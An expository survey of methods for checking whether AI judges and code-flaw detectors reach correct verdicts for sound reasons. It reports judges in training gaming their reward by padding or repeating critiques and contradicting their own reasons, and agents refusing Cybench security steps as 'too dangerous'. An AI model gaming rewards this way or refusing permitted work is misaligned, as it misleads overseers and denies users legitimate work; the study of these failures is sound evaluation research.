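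Anders and colleagues alter the data instead of penalising the map. In one of their methods, they add the unwanted cue to training pictures of every class and then continue the training. A copyright tag that appears on cars and aeroplanes as often as on horses no longer helps the model tell them apart, so the model should rely on it less. The method requires knowing what the cue is and being able to reproduce it, which is simple for a copyright tag and much harder for a difference in how two hospitals expose their X-rays.

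## Requiring written reasons from judges

If experts have recorded a reference rationale for a case, an examiner can grade a judge's written reasons as well as its verdict. A judge that guesses may well pick the right verdict, but it is much less likely to name the fault the experts found. Even when a judge's stated reason matches the experts', it may not be what led the judge to its verdict.

### Getting reasons that someone can mark

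Most explanations are too vague to grade. For example, "Response B is clearer and more helpful" would fit almost any case in which an expert preferred B. Examiners can avoid this by controlling the form of the judge's reasons.

A judge should give its reasons before its verdict. A language model generates text in order, each piece depending on what precedes it, so a reason written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend this order and add that early explanations show where the instructions have confused the judge. They expect less benefit with models that already reason at length before answering. Putting the reasons first allows them to affect the verdict but doesn't guarantee that they will, because the model might have given the same verdict anyway.

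A judge's reasons are easier to mark as a list of separate points than as a paragraph. If a paragraph contains three complaints and only one is right, the examiner has to decide whether the whole paragraph counts as right. With a list, the examiner can mark each complaint separately.

An examiner may also limit the number of reasons a judge can give. Without a limit, a judge can list every fault that might apply, and some will match the experts' reasons. A limit of five shows whether the judge can pick out the important faults, although five reasons can't cover all of the experts' reasons when they give six or seven.

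The examiner can number the passages of the material and require the judge to cite them. Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes report content that is clearly not there, and that having to cite the relevant section reduces these false reports. Citations help less when the judge reports that something never happened, because the evidence for that is the whole document.

### Transcript scanners

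AI agents leave transcripts of their messages, commands and results, usually far more than anyone can read. The transcripts can explain a bad score. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that an agent may fail because of a bug or because it refused the task, and neither reflects its ability. AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs *scanners* over transcripts. A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern, from a keyword search to a judge.

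Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, part of the documentation for its tool Scout, gives the default instructions for a judge. The judge receives a transcript with numbered messages (M1, M2 and so on) and a question, such as whether the assistant refused the user's request. It must explain its assessment, cite messages by number, and put its answer on the last line. In the example given, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi, and the judge answers "yes" and cites M2, where the assistant declines. Scout stores the answer, explanation and citations separately. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, it also converts each cited number into a reference that a reviewer can click in Scout's viewer to read the original message.

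Scout's default instructions put the explanation first, but developers can easily reverse the order by accident. Scout lets them define a form for the judge to fill in, and one example in the documentation puts the field for the category of problem before the field for the reason. If the model fills in the fields in that order, it chooses the category before it writes the reason.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. The agents scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some transcripts, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many of these cases because the models worded their refusals in different ways. The researchers then built a scanner that sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect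 refusal and persistent refusal. In early runs, the scanner's judge sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to clarify its instructions.

They then compared the scanner's verdicts on 400 samples with labels from a researcher. The usual summary of such a comparison is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of reported refusals that were real and recall is the share of real refusals that the scanner reported. F1 was 0.998 for refusal against no refusal, and 99.0% of the four-way labels were correct. (Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which of them earned the score.) After reviewing the results, they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable,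 and ran the scanner on the validation set again. A score from that second run would probably be too favourable, because they had revised the definition with those transcripts in view.

Scores of this kind measure only the verdicts. Meridian Labs' *Validation* describes a procedure in which a developer lists transcripts with the expected answers, and Scout checks whether the scanner's answers match. Suppose an agent refuses in message 30, but the scanner answers "yes" because of message 4, where the agent apologised for a typo. The answer matches, so the check counts it as a success. An F1 of 0.998 therefore does not measure how many of the explanations pointed to the actual refusal.

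The check is even looser for scanners that return several findings per transcript. If any finding with a given label has the expected value, the transcript passes for that label. A scanner that reports one real instance of deception and four nonexistent ones therefore passes. Taken literally, the rule also passes a transcript with one "true" and one "false" finding, whichever value the developer expected.

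Scout supports a stricter test because it accepts message numbers and custom comparison rules. A developer could record the message where each refusal occurs and require the scanner to cite it. That would catch the scanner that relied on the apology, but not one that cites the right message and misdescribes it. Someone still has to read a sample of the explanations, including some from transcripts where the scanner found nothing.

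### Rationale Consistency

Reading explanations by hand is slow, and a language model can do some of the marking if human reasons are available for comparison. Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, do this for judges that compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. They start from HelpSteer3, a collection in which human experts recorded both their preferences and their reasons. Their measure, *Rationale Consistency*, takes five steps:

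1. Split the experts' comments into separate points. GPT-5 does this, keeping concrete faults and dropping vague, duplicate or contradictory remarks.
2. Have the judge list five reasons in order of importance and then give its verdict.
3. Have another language model score how fully each human point is covered by a reason of the judge's, from 0 to 1. A reason that doesn't locate the fault scores 0.
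4. Pair the judge's reasons with the human points, using each at most once, so that the total score is as high as possible.
5. Divide the total by the number of human points, and average the result over all cases.

In symbols, if s_ij is the score for human point i and the judge's reason j, and R_h is the list of human points in a case, then

S = max over one-to-one pairings of Σ s_ij,

Rationale Consistency = average over cases of S / |R_h|.

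The splitting step discards much of what the experts wrote. In one case, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Three experts preferred the response that found no support for this, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to three faults in the other response: it suggested without evidence that the minister Geoffrey Howe had called himself "mesmerized", never refuted the user's claim, and digressed about metaphors. GPT-5 dropped the remark that the better response was "less subjective" because that was only an opinion. The researchers inspected 93 such lists and judged them faithful to the original comments.

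One-to-one pairing stops a judge from earning several marks with one broad reason. Suppose the experts make two points about an advert, that it is too long and that it leaves out the product's name. The judge writes "it is too long and omits the name", which scores 1 on both points, and "it runs over the limit", which scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Counting the broad reason twice would give full marks. One-to-one pairing gives at most 1.75 out of 2, by matching the broad reason to the missing name and the narrow one to the length.

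The clearest example in the study compares two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. A user wants short adverts for a game called Tips that include the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B to response A. They noted that A leaves out the name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Both models also picked B. o3-mini's reasons included B's emojis, its clear labels and its heading "Under 100 Characters", which the model accepted as evidence of B's length. None of these reasons matched the experts' points. o3 matched three of the four points by finding that A was too long, that A lacked the name and that B lacked the phrase about playing in advance.

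One of o3's three matches is a fault in the response it preferred. A judge therefore scores higher on this measure for noticing what the experts noticed, including points that count against its own verdict.

Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,000 cases, with 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. Models with more accurate verdicts generally gave better reasons. But o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, and its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored well below it on reasons. Even the best models had a Rationale Consistency of only around 0.4.

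The limit of five reasons does not explain such a low figure. Each case has three to seven human points, so a perfect judge would score at most 5/6 on a case with six points and 5/7 on one with seven. But the average of 4.37 points limits how many cases can be that long, and a perfect judge would still score at least 0.90 overall. Disagreement among people may explain more of the low figure. Two experts who prefer the same response can have different reasons. Marking a second expert's list in the same way would show how high a person scores, as the second group of radiologists did for heat maps.

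Replacing the marking model with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). On 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85). These checks show that the measure is stable, but not that a reason missing from the experts' list is a bad one, which every version of the test assumes.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model with its own goals that behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue those goals later. A judge that picks the better advert but praises its emojis gives no evidence of such a plan. *R-Align* (2026) uses the plainer term "spurious correctness" for a correct preference with unsound reasoning.

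### Why preferences come with flawed reasons so often

How often judges give flawed reasons for correct verdicts depends on the task. Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges on HelpSteer3 with models solving mathematical problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the reasoning in both, comparing it with the experts' critique in HelpSteer3 and with a correct solution in mathematics. On HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct preferences, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare for every model.

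In one example, a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. An expert preferred A because B contained historical errors, such as attributing the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge also chose A, but wrote that both answers were factually correct and that A was better organised.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the number of possible answers. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number in a mathematical problem, because there are so many wrong ones, but it can more easily lead to the right preference, which has only two possible values. For this reason, people who train models on mathematics often delete multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open ones, but a comparison of two responses can't be rewritten that way.

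The figures roughly fit this explanation. If every wrong preference were a failed guess, the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 would imply that 22% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct preferences were lucky guesses, 24% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 54% of RM-R1's. The shares of flawed critiques are similar in size and put the judges in the same order. But the two tasks are also marked differently. A mathematical solution is valid if its steps are valid, even if it takes a different route from the reference solution, whereas a critique counts as flawed if it raises a different point from the expert's. Some of the 26% to 44% may therefore come from the marking.

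### Choosing a marker

An examiner could avoid the need for human critiques by asking a language model whether the judge's critique is right. Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared this method with matching the judge's critique against the experts' critiques. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and counted how often each method agreed with their labels.

| Marking model | Assesses the critique directly | Matches it to all human points | Matches it to core human points |
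|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 42 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 38 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 37 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

All three models did better at matching than at direct assessment. Direct assessment requires the marker to work out what is wrong with the two responses, which repeats the judge's task. To match two lists, it only has to recognise where they make the same point. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, gained the most. It was wrong so often when assessing critiques directly that reversing every answer would have scored 36.

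With only 49 critiques, a score of 42 has a margin of error of about five critiques either way, so the table doesn't show whether core points are better than all points. The advantage of matching over direct assessment is larger and more consistent. Still, the test may favour matching if the people who labelled the critiques had read the experts' reasons first.

The last column counts only *core* points, which are reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the expert found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, nothing else counts. The marker matches the judge's core points to the expert's and computes F1 from precision (the share of the judge's core points that match) and recall (the share of the expert's that match). A critique passes if F1 is above 0.5. For example, if the expert has two core points and the judge gives three, one of which matches, precision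 is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique fails. If the judge had given only the matching point, precision would be 1 and F1 would be 0.67, so the critique would pass.

### When the mark becomes a reward

Reward models are judges whose scores are used to train other models, and they must be trained too. In both studies, training samples eight outputs from the judge for each case, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If only the verdict is rewarded and all eight verdicts are right, the scores are equal and the judge learns nothing from the case. Scoring the reasons as well can still distinguish a careful comparison from a lucky guess.

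Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply the two marks:

reward = rationale reward × outcome reward.

The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong, and a correct verdict earns nothing if no reason matches. The rationale reward is the *average precision* of the judge's list:

average precision = (sum of P@k over the positions k that hold a matched reason) / |R_h|,

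where P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose that there are four human points and the judge matches two of them. If the matches are in positions 1 and 3, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If they are in positions 4 and 5, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. The judge therefore gains by putting the important reasons first.

The table compares judges trained with this product and with the outcome reward alone.

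| Rationale Consistency | Before training | Outcome reward only | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 cases | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

The rise from 25% to 37% is partly to be expected, because the judge trained on points drawn from the same collection with the same splitting method and could learn what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention. On creative writing, with other annotators, the gain was only 1.4 percentage points. The reasons got worse under the outcome reward, which trains on verdicts alone, and this result is more informative because it occurred on both sets. The rationale reward prevented that decline even where it added little.

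During training, the two versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the decline. Binghai Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label the faults in individual reasons. With the outcome reward alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the product, it fell to 0.05%. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their judges' vocabulary. The judge trained on outcomes relied on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the one also rewarded for its critiques used more words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated".

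The judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. Compared with the outcome reward alone, the product raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between responses, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult knowledge and reasoning tasks. A 14-billion-parameter judge improved from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. These results are stronger evidence than the rise in Rationale Consistency, because both benchmarks score verdicts, using labels based mostly on checkable correctness, so a judge could not improve its scores just by learning to phrase reasons as the annotators do.

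The improvement partly carried over to models trained with these judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, a language model trained with the product-based judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-only judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues add the marks instead of multiplying them. A wrong verdict earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one with a passing critique earns 1 + λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the marker mistakenly rejects a sound critique, multiplying gives a correct verdict the same reward as a wrong one, while adding only withholds the bonus. However, adding still rewards correct verdicts that were lucky guesses.

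### Stretching a small supply of human reasons

Human critiques are expensive, and most collections of preferences don't have them. Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained a judge on 164,062 pairs of responses, of which 36,255 had human critiques. They tried rewarding critiques on those pairs and verdicts alone on the rest, but this did worse than rewarding verdicts alone on every pair. They suspect that the two kinds of reward gave the judge conflicting signals.

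Their solution is *MetaRM*, a second model that learns to predict the reward. Its input is the request, the two responses and the judge's critique, and its target is the reward that the judge earned by comparison with a human critique. It can then estimate the bonus for pairs that have no human critique. At each step of training, the program

1. samples new critiques from the judge,
2. marks those for which a human critique exists,
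3. updates MetaRM on these marks,
4. uses the updated MetaRM to score the rest, and
5. updates the judge on both sets of rewards.

Updating MetaRM throughout training is important because the judge's critiques change as the judge learns. A version trained once and then frozen started with similar accuracy but gradually became less reliable. In an experiment that split HelpSteer3 in half, the updated MetaRM with half of the human critiques did about as well as using all of them.

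With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks, up from 61.6% with the same training but no reward for critiques. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The gain is modest, though the judge improved on all seven benchmarks.

### How judges game the mark

A judge in training will learn to exploit whatever its scoring fails to penalise. Zongqi Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, and the judge learned to write too many critiques. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Suppose an expert makes four points. A judge that lists 20 complaints and matches three of those points has a recall of 75%, while a judge that lists four and matches two has a recall of 50%. The long list has the lower F1 score, 0.25 compared with 0.50, because F1 also penalises complaints that match none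 of the expert's points.

F1 delayed the problem but did not remove it. Late in a long training run, the judge began to repeat the same critique. Its responses became very long and its reward for critiques rose, while its verdicts got worse. The researchers changed the marker's instructions so that it checks for repetition first and gives repetitive critiques a score of zero.

When Binghai Wang and colleagues dropped the outcome reward and rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, since the reward no longer depended on the verdict. Zongqi Wang and colleagues rewarded good critiques even when the verdict was wrong. Average accuracy fell to 62.8%, and the critiques' similarity to human ones stagnated or declined late in training.

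Average precision favors long lists, because an extra reason at the end can add to the sum if it matches and subtracts nothing if it doesn't. Binghai Wang and colleagues limit the list to five reasons when they evaluate a judge, but not when they train it. The limit in evaluation makes it unlikely that longer lists explain the rise to 37%, but a judge trained for longer could still learn to pad its lists.

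### Valid reasons that nobody recorded

All of these marks depend on the human list being complete, and it may not be. A judge can have a good reason that no expert wrote down. Experts often stop once they have justified their choice, and the splitting step removes further points. In the Thatcher case, one expert noted that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it made the list. When GPT-5 later judged the same case, it mentioned Douglas Hurd in one of its reasons, but the list no longer had a human point to match it.

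The effect of an unlisted reason on the score depends on the formula. Rationale Consistency is a form of recall, so an unlisted reason can lower the score only by taking one of the five places from a listed one. GPT-5 still scored 100% in the Thatcher case because its other reasons covered all three points. With F1, every unlisted reason lowers precision, even if it is valid. A developer therefore has to choose between recall, which encourages padding, and F1, which discourages padding but also penalises valid reasons that aren't on the list.

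Counting only core points is one reply to the objection, since experts may differ on minor faults but should agree more often on a decisive one, such as a false claim or a broken length limit. This works less well when the choice is a matter of taste. Zongqi Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer3's critiques may not carry over to populations with different preferences, such as those in other regions or cultures.

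The 49 hand-labelled critiques provide another reply, because their labels record whether a critique was correct, not whether it resembled an expert's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these critiques by matching core points, it disagreed with the labels on four of them, or 8%. Even if all four were sound critiques that it wrongly rejected, and it made such errors at the same rate in the larger test, its share of flawed critiques behind correct preferences would fall only from 26% to about 18%. The sample is too small to rule out an error rate twice as high, which would reduce the share to about 10%. Unlisted reasons could therefore explain much of the problem, but probably not all of it.

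A more radical reply is to drop the human list. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, assess whether a rationale is valid and consistent with the verdict, without using a reference explanation. When several sampled judgments reach the same correct verdict, their method ranks the rationales and trains the judge to prefer the stronger ones. They report better results than strong existing judges on several benchmarks. The method can credit valid reasons that no expert thought of, but it relies again on direct assessment, the weakest method in the comparison of markers. That comparison used a single simple set of instructions and 49 critiques, so a more careful procedure may well do better. An examiner could test this by having experts check a random sample of the accepted reasons that are not on the human list.

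## Software flaw detectors whose reasons can be checked against a documented cause

The reference rationale for a known security flaw in software is usually better than an expert's list of reasons for preferring one advert to another, which may leave out good reasons. A public catalogue describes the cause of the flaw, and the developers have published a repair, often with a discussion of what was wrong. An examiner can give a language model the faulty code, ask whether it contains a flaw and why, and mark the reason right or wrong. The faulty and repaired code form a minimal pair, since they are nearly identical but only the faulty version has the flaw. Most of these tests use one function at a time, a named block of code that does one job.

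The repair does not always show where the fault is. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, identified the faulty statements in 200 functions and found that the repairs had changed only 37% of those statements. Developers had typically added a check before the faulty statement rather than changing the statement itself. Scoring a model's stated cause against the changed lines would therefore reward it for locating the repair. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites a benchmark in which one catalogued flaw in six can't be recognised from the code alone, and reports a shortage of reference causes not written by language models.

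### Marking the verdict and the cause together

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write the reference causes from catalogue entries, code changes and developers' discussions. Two of the researchers then worked out the causes of 100 flaws without seeing GPT-5's answers, and agreed with it on all 100. People also settled 14 cases where the evidence seemed to conflict. These 114 flaws and their repaired versions gave 228 samples.

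Ten models examined every sample with two prompts. The basic prompt supplied the code and its context, and the second also named a category of flaw and asked whether the code contained it. GPT-5 then compared each model's stated cause with the reference cause.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined a function with a flawed call to strncpy, a standard command for copying text. The call reads beyond the data it should. The model correctly classified the function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a different command, sprintf, and described the use of strncpy as "good practice". A developer who followed this report would probably change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

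The scoring depends on the truth, the prediction and the reason:

| Code | Model's verdict | Model's reason | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Flawed | Names the documented cause | Hit |
| Flawed | Flawed | Names another cause | Miss |
| Flawed | Sound | Not needed | Miss |
| Repaired | Sound | Not needed | Correct rejection |
| Repaired | Flawed | Claims that the repaired flaw remains | False alarm |
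| Repaired | Flawed | Raises another concern, or recognises the repair | Correct rejection |

Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong reason. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the category.

These correct verdicts include cases where a model called a repaired function sound. Grok-4, for example, gave 128 correct verdicts with the basic prompt, but only 114 functions were flawed. The share of wrong causes among detected flaws can therefore be much higher than 30%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged over 80% of the flawed functions with the basic prompt but named the right cause for less than 10%, so it was wrong about the cause of at least seven in every eight flaws it flagged.

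People checked 200 reasons that GPT-5 had marked right and 200 it had marked wrong. They disagreed with 1.5% of the "right" marks and 9% of the "wrong" ones, so GPT-5 was more often too strict than too lenient. If the same error rates apply to correct verdicts, the share of them with wrong reasons falls from 30.3% to about 29%. But only a quarter of the reasons marked wrong came with correct verdicts, and GPT-5 is most likely to have wrongly rejected reasons in that quarter. If all the wrongly rejected reasons came with correct verdicts, the share would be about 21%.

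Every model gave the right reasons for both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. That figure is a share of all pairs, so it doesn't support Lu and colleagues' inference that a model that has identified a flaw fails to understand the repair more than 70% of the time. For example, a model that identified the flaw in half of the pairs and handled both versions correctly in 29% would have succeeded on the repair in 58% of the pairs where it identified the flaw.

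### Rescoring a detector

Suppose that a detector examines 100 flawed functions and their repaired versions. It flags 80 of the flawed functions, misses 20 and raises 30 false alarms. The F1 score can be written as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

which gives 160/210, or 0.76. If 24 of the 80 hits name the wrong cause and count as misses, the detector has 56 hits and 44 misses. Its F1 falls to 112/186, or 0.60.

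This can change which detector ranks first. A more cautious detector with 66 hits, 34 misses and 30 false alarms has an F1 of 0.67 on labels alone, below the other detector's 0.76. If it gives the wrong cause for only four of its hits, its score falls to 0.65 and it moves ahead.

The rule treats a report with the wrong cause as if the detector had reported nothing. This is lenient, because someone still has to read the report and may edit the wrong line. Counting each of the 24 reports as both a miss and a false alarm lowers the first detector's F1 to 0.53. Pinzger and colleagues apply this stricter rule when they score individual statements in flawed functions.

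### What goes wrong in the reasons

Lu and colleagues read 400 of the answers and sorted the faulty reasoning into 12 types. GPT-5 then assigned these types to all 2,846 reasons it had marked wrong, including those that came with wrong verdicts. Its agreement with the human coders, corrected for chance, was 0.72.

Two groups of errors were the most common for every model. In one, the model misread the code, for example by losing track of how a value changes or misjudging when a branch runs. In the other, it interpreted parts of the code correctly but reasoned poorly, often collecting evidence for a flaw while ignoring an existing check that ruled it out. Errors also led to further errors, since a misread branch could become a false premise in a later step.

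Models less often cited variables or commands that were not in the code. A grader that checks only whether the quoted code exists would therefore accept many of the wrong reasons.

### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

A model might name the right cause because the code resembles a familiar example. To test for this, Lu and colleagues took 100 short programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of programs with deliberate flaws. They removed comments and names that revealed the answer, then made changes that should not affect behaviour, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They left the flawed lines alone. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two people checked that it still behaved the same way.

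With the basic prompt, the average F1 for reasons across the ten models fell from 53.5% to 26.8%. When the prompt named the category of flaw, it fell from 62.0% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69.1% to 22.9% with the basic prompt, but only from 96.0% to 80.0% with the category. With the category, Claude Sonnet 4 instead improved from 51.5% to 57.8%, and its answers showed that it had recognised the inserted changes as such.

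Lu and colleagues attribute the losses to reliance on irrelevant surface features. But the rewritten programs were also harder to follow, because a reader has to trace the added code to find that it never runs. Separate scores for renamed variables and for added code would help distinguish the two explanations. The paper also leaves open whether the original programs in the comparison still contained the revealing comments and names. If they did, removing those hints caused some of the loss.

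### Access to the whole repository

A function may look safe or faulty only because the evidence to the contrary is in another file. In an example from *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026), a function checks for permission before it publishes a draft, so it appears protected. Other files in the repository (the project's full code) show that the check should apply to the particular draft but doesn't.

Their method gives a strong model the task of forming a hypothesis about the flaw and requesting evidence. A cheaper model searches the repository and reports back. Sun and Meng compared this with giving the strong model the function alone, on 100 flawed Python functions and their repaired versions. For every flaw that a model flagged, GPT-4.1 checked four points in its explanation: the type of flaw, its location, its root cause and how it could cause harm. They call a correct "vulnerable" verdict with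 an inaccurate explanation a lucky hit:

Lucky Hit Rate = hits with an inaccurate explanation / all hits.

Here a "hit" is any flawed function that the model flags, whatever its reason. In the rescoring example, the rate is 24/80, or 30%.

| Model | What it could read | Flaws flagged (of 100) | With the right reason | Lucky Hit Rate | False alarms (of 100) | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
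| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function | 39 | 23 | 41% | 32 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Repository | 80 | 36 | 55% | 45 | 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | Function | 54 | 29 | 46% | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-4.7 | Repository | 59 | 32 | 46% | 38 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | Function | 42 | 31 | 26% | 25 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | Repository | 53 | 36 | 32% | 28 | 30 |

Repository access improved the verdicts of all three models, but the Lucky Hit Rate rose for two of them and hardly changed for the third. Together, the models flagged 57 more flaws with the repository than without it, and correctly explained 21 more.

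Sun and Meng suggest that the rate rose because the additional flaws were harder to explain. One could test this by comparing the rates on only the flaws that a model flagged under both conditions. They also found that when models gave a wrong explanation, it was often "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was.

Testing the repaired versions exposes many of the lucky hits, because a complaint unrelated to the documented flaw usually applies just as well after the repair. Every row of the table has at least as many false alarms as lucky hits. But a detector can judge both versions correctly and still give a wrong reason. With repository access, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 42 pairs correctly but gave the right reason only 36 times, so at least six of those pairs were partly luck.

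Errors in GPT-4.1's grading are unlikely to explain the result. On 50 sampled explanations, GPT-4.1 agreed with one security researcher 96% of the time and with another 94% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

More recent models with repository access still have lucky hits. In the study by Pinzger and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at the highest effort tested, flagged 187 of 200 flawed functions. It identified a faulty statement with an acceptable explanation in 146 of them, so its Lucky Hit Rate was 22%. The much smaller Qwen 3.8 had a rate of 37%. The study's standard is stricter about location because the model had to report the right line.

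### The model may have found a different real flaw

The catalogue entry documents one flaw, but a function can have several, so a reason that doesn't match the entry may still be true. Even a wrong reason may be reasonable given the code the model could read. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function whose counter is too small for long inputs. GPT-4o flagged the function for never checking that a message has at least 12 bytes. The rest of the program guarantees that length, but GPT-4o didn't receive the code that shows this.

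Studies differ in how they score a model that names another flaw:

| Scoring rule | In flawed code | In repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, lenient | Miss | Correct rejection |
| Li and colleagues, strict | Miss | The model sets the concern aside and tries again |
| Lu and colleagues | Miss | Correct rejection |
| Sun and Meng | Lucky hit | False alarm |
| Pinzger and colleagues | Miss | False alarm |

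Li and colleagues' strict rule addresses a weakness in their lenient one. A model may report an unrelated concern in the repaired code when it would also still report the original flaw. Under the strict rule, the examiner tells the model to ignore the unrelated concern and check the code again, for up to four rounds. If the model then reports the repaired flaw, the answer counts as a false alarm. *VulInstruct* (2025) describes the same procedure.

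For flawed code, Li and colleagues accept an answer that lists several causes if the documented one is among them. This avoids penalizing a model that finds two real flaws, but it also rewards long lists of guesses, as scoring by recall did when training judges.

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. Pinzger and colleagues scored the same answers from Opus 5.5 in three ways. The model classified 42% of pairs of flawed and repaired functions correctly by label alone, and 36.5% when it also had to give a matching line and explanation for the flawed version. Under the more lenient rule of Li and colleagues, which doesn't require a matching line, the figure was 75.5%. Opus 5.5 had flagged 54% of the repaired functions, and under the lenient rule such a flag counts as an error only if it points to the flaw that the developers repaired.

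The 36.5% score is too low if most of those other complaints were real flaws, but if most were imaginary, the 75.5% score is too high because Opus 5.5 gets credit for false alarms. Security experts could estimate how many were real by investigating a random sample.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reason with the code instead of a documented cause. The model fills in a structured record of the variables involved, the operations on them, the order of events and the conclusion. A program then checks, for example, whether each operation exists in the code and whether the conclusion follows from the record. Errors were about as common in the records for correct verdicts as in those for incorrect ones. For instance, 39% of the records in each group had mistakes in the order of events.

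This kind of check can accept a reason for an undocumented flaw, but it also fails a record that leaves out a relevant variable, even if the explanation of the flaw is right. This may partly explain why the error rates were so similar for correct and incorrect verdicts.

Hu and colleagues also report that a language model marking free-form explanations found no error in 86.8% of the cases where their program had found one. The program was marking records that the models had written separately from their explanations, so some of the explanations may not have contained the error.

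### Training on structured reasons

Lu and colleagues' method, DAGVUL, trains models to write their reasons as a graph. Some steps are facts taken directly from the code, and others are inferences that cite the earlier steps they depend on. Every chain of steps should end with the conclusion either that a flaw exists or that an existing safeguard prevents it.

The models first learned from 8,157 worked examples. In a second stage, they received one reward when all their chains of reasoning reached a conclusion and another when the conclusion matched the documented cause. Neither reward depended on whether the steps in between were true, so a model could receive both with a faulty argument.

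The test used 114 code samples, half of them flawed. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Model and method | Category named? | Right causes (of 57) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, step by step | No | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAGVUL | No | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, untrained, step by step | Yes | 31 | 32 | 51.7% |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, trained on ordinary written reasons | Yes | 43 | 33 | 64.7% |
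| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, DAGVUL | Yes | 43 | 9 | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given similar past cases | Yes | 43 | 13 | 76.1% |

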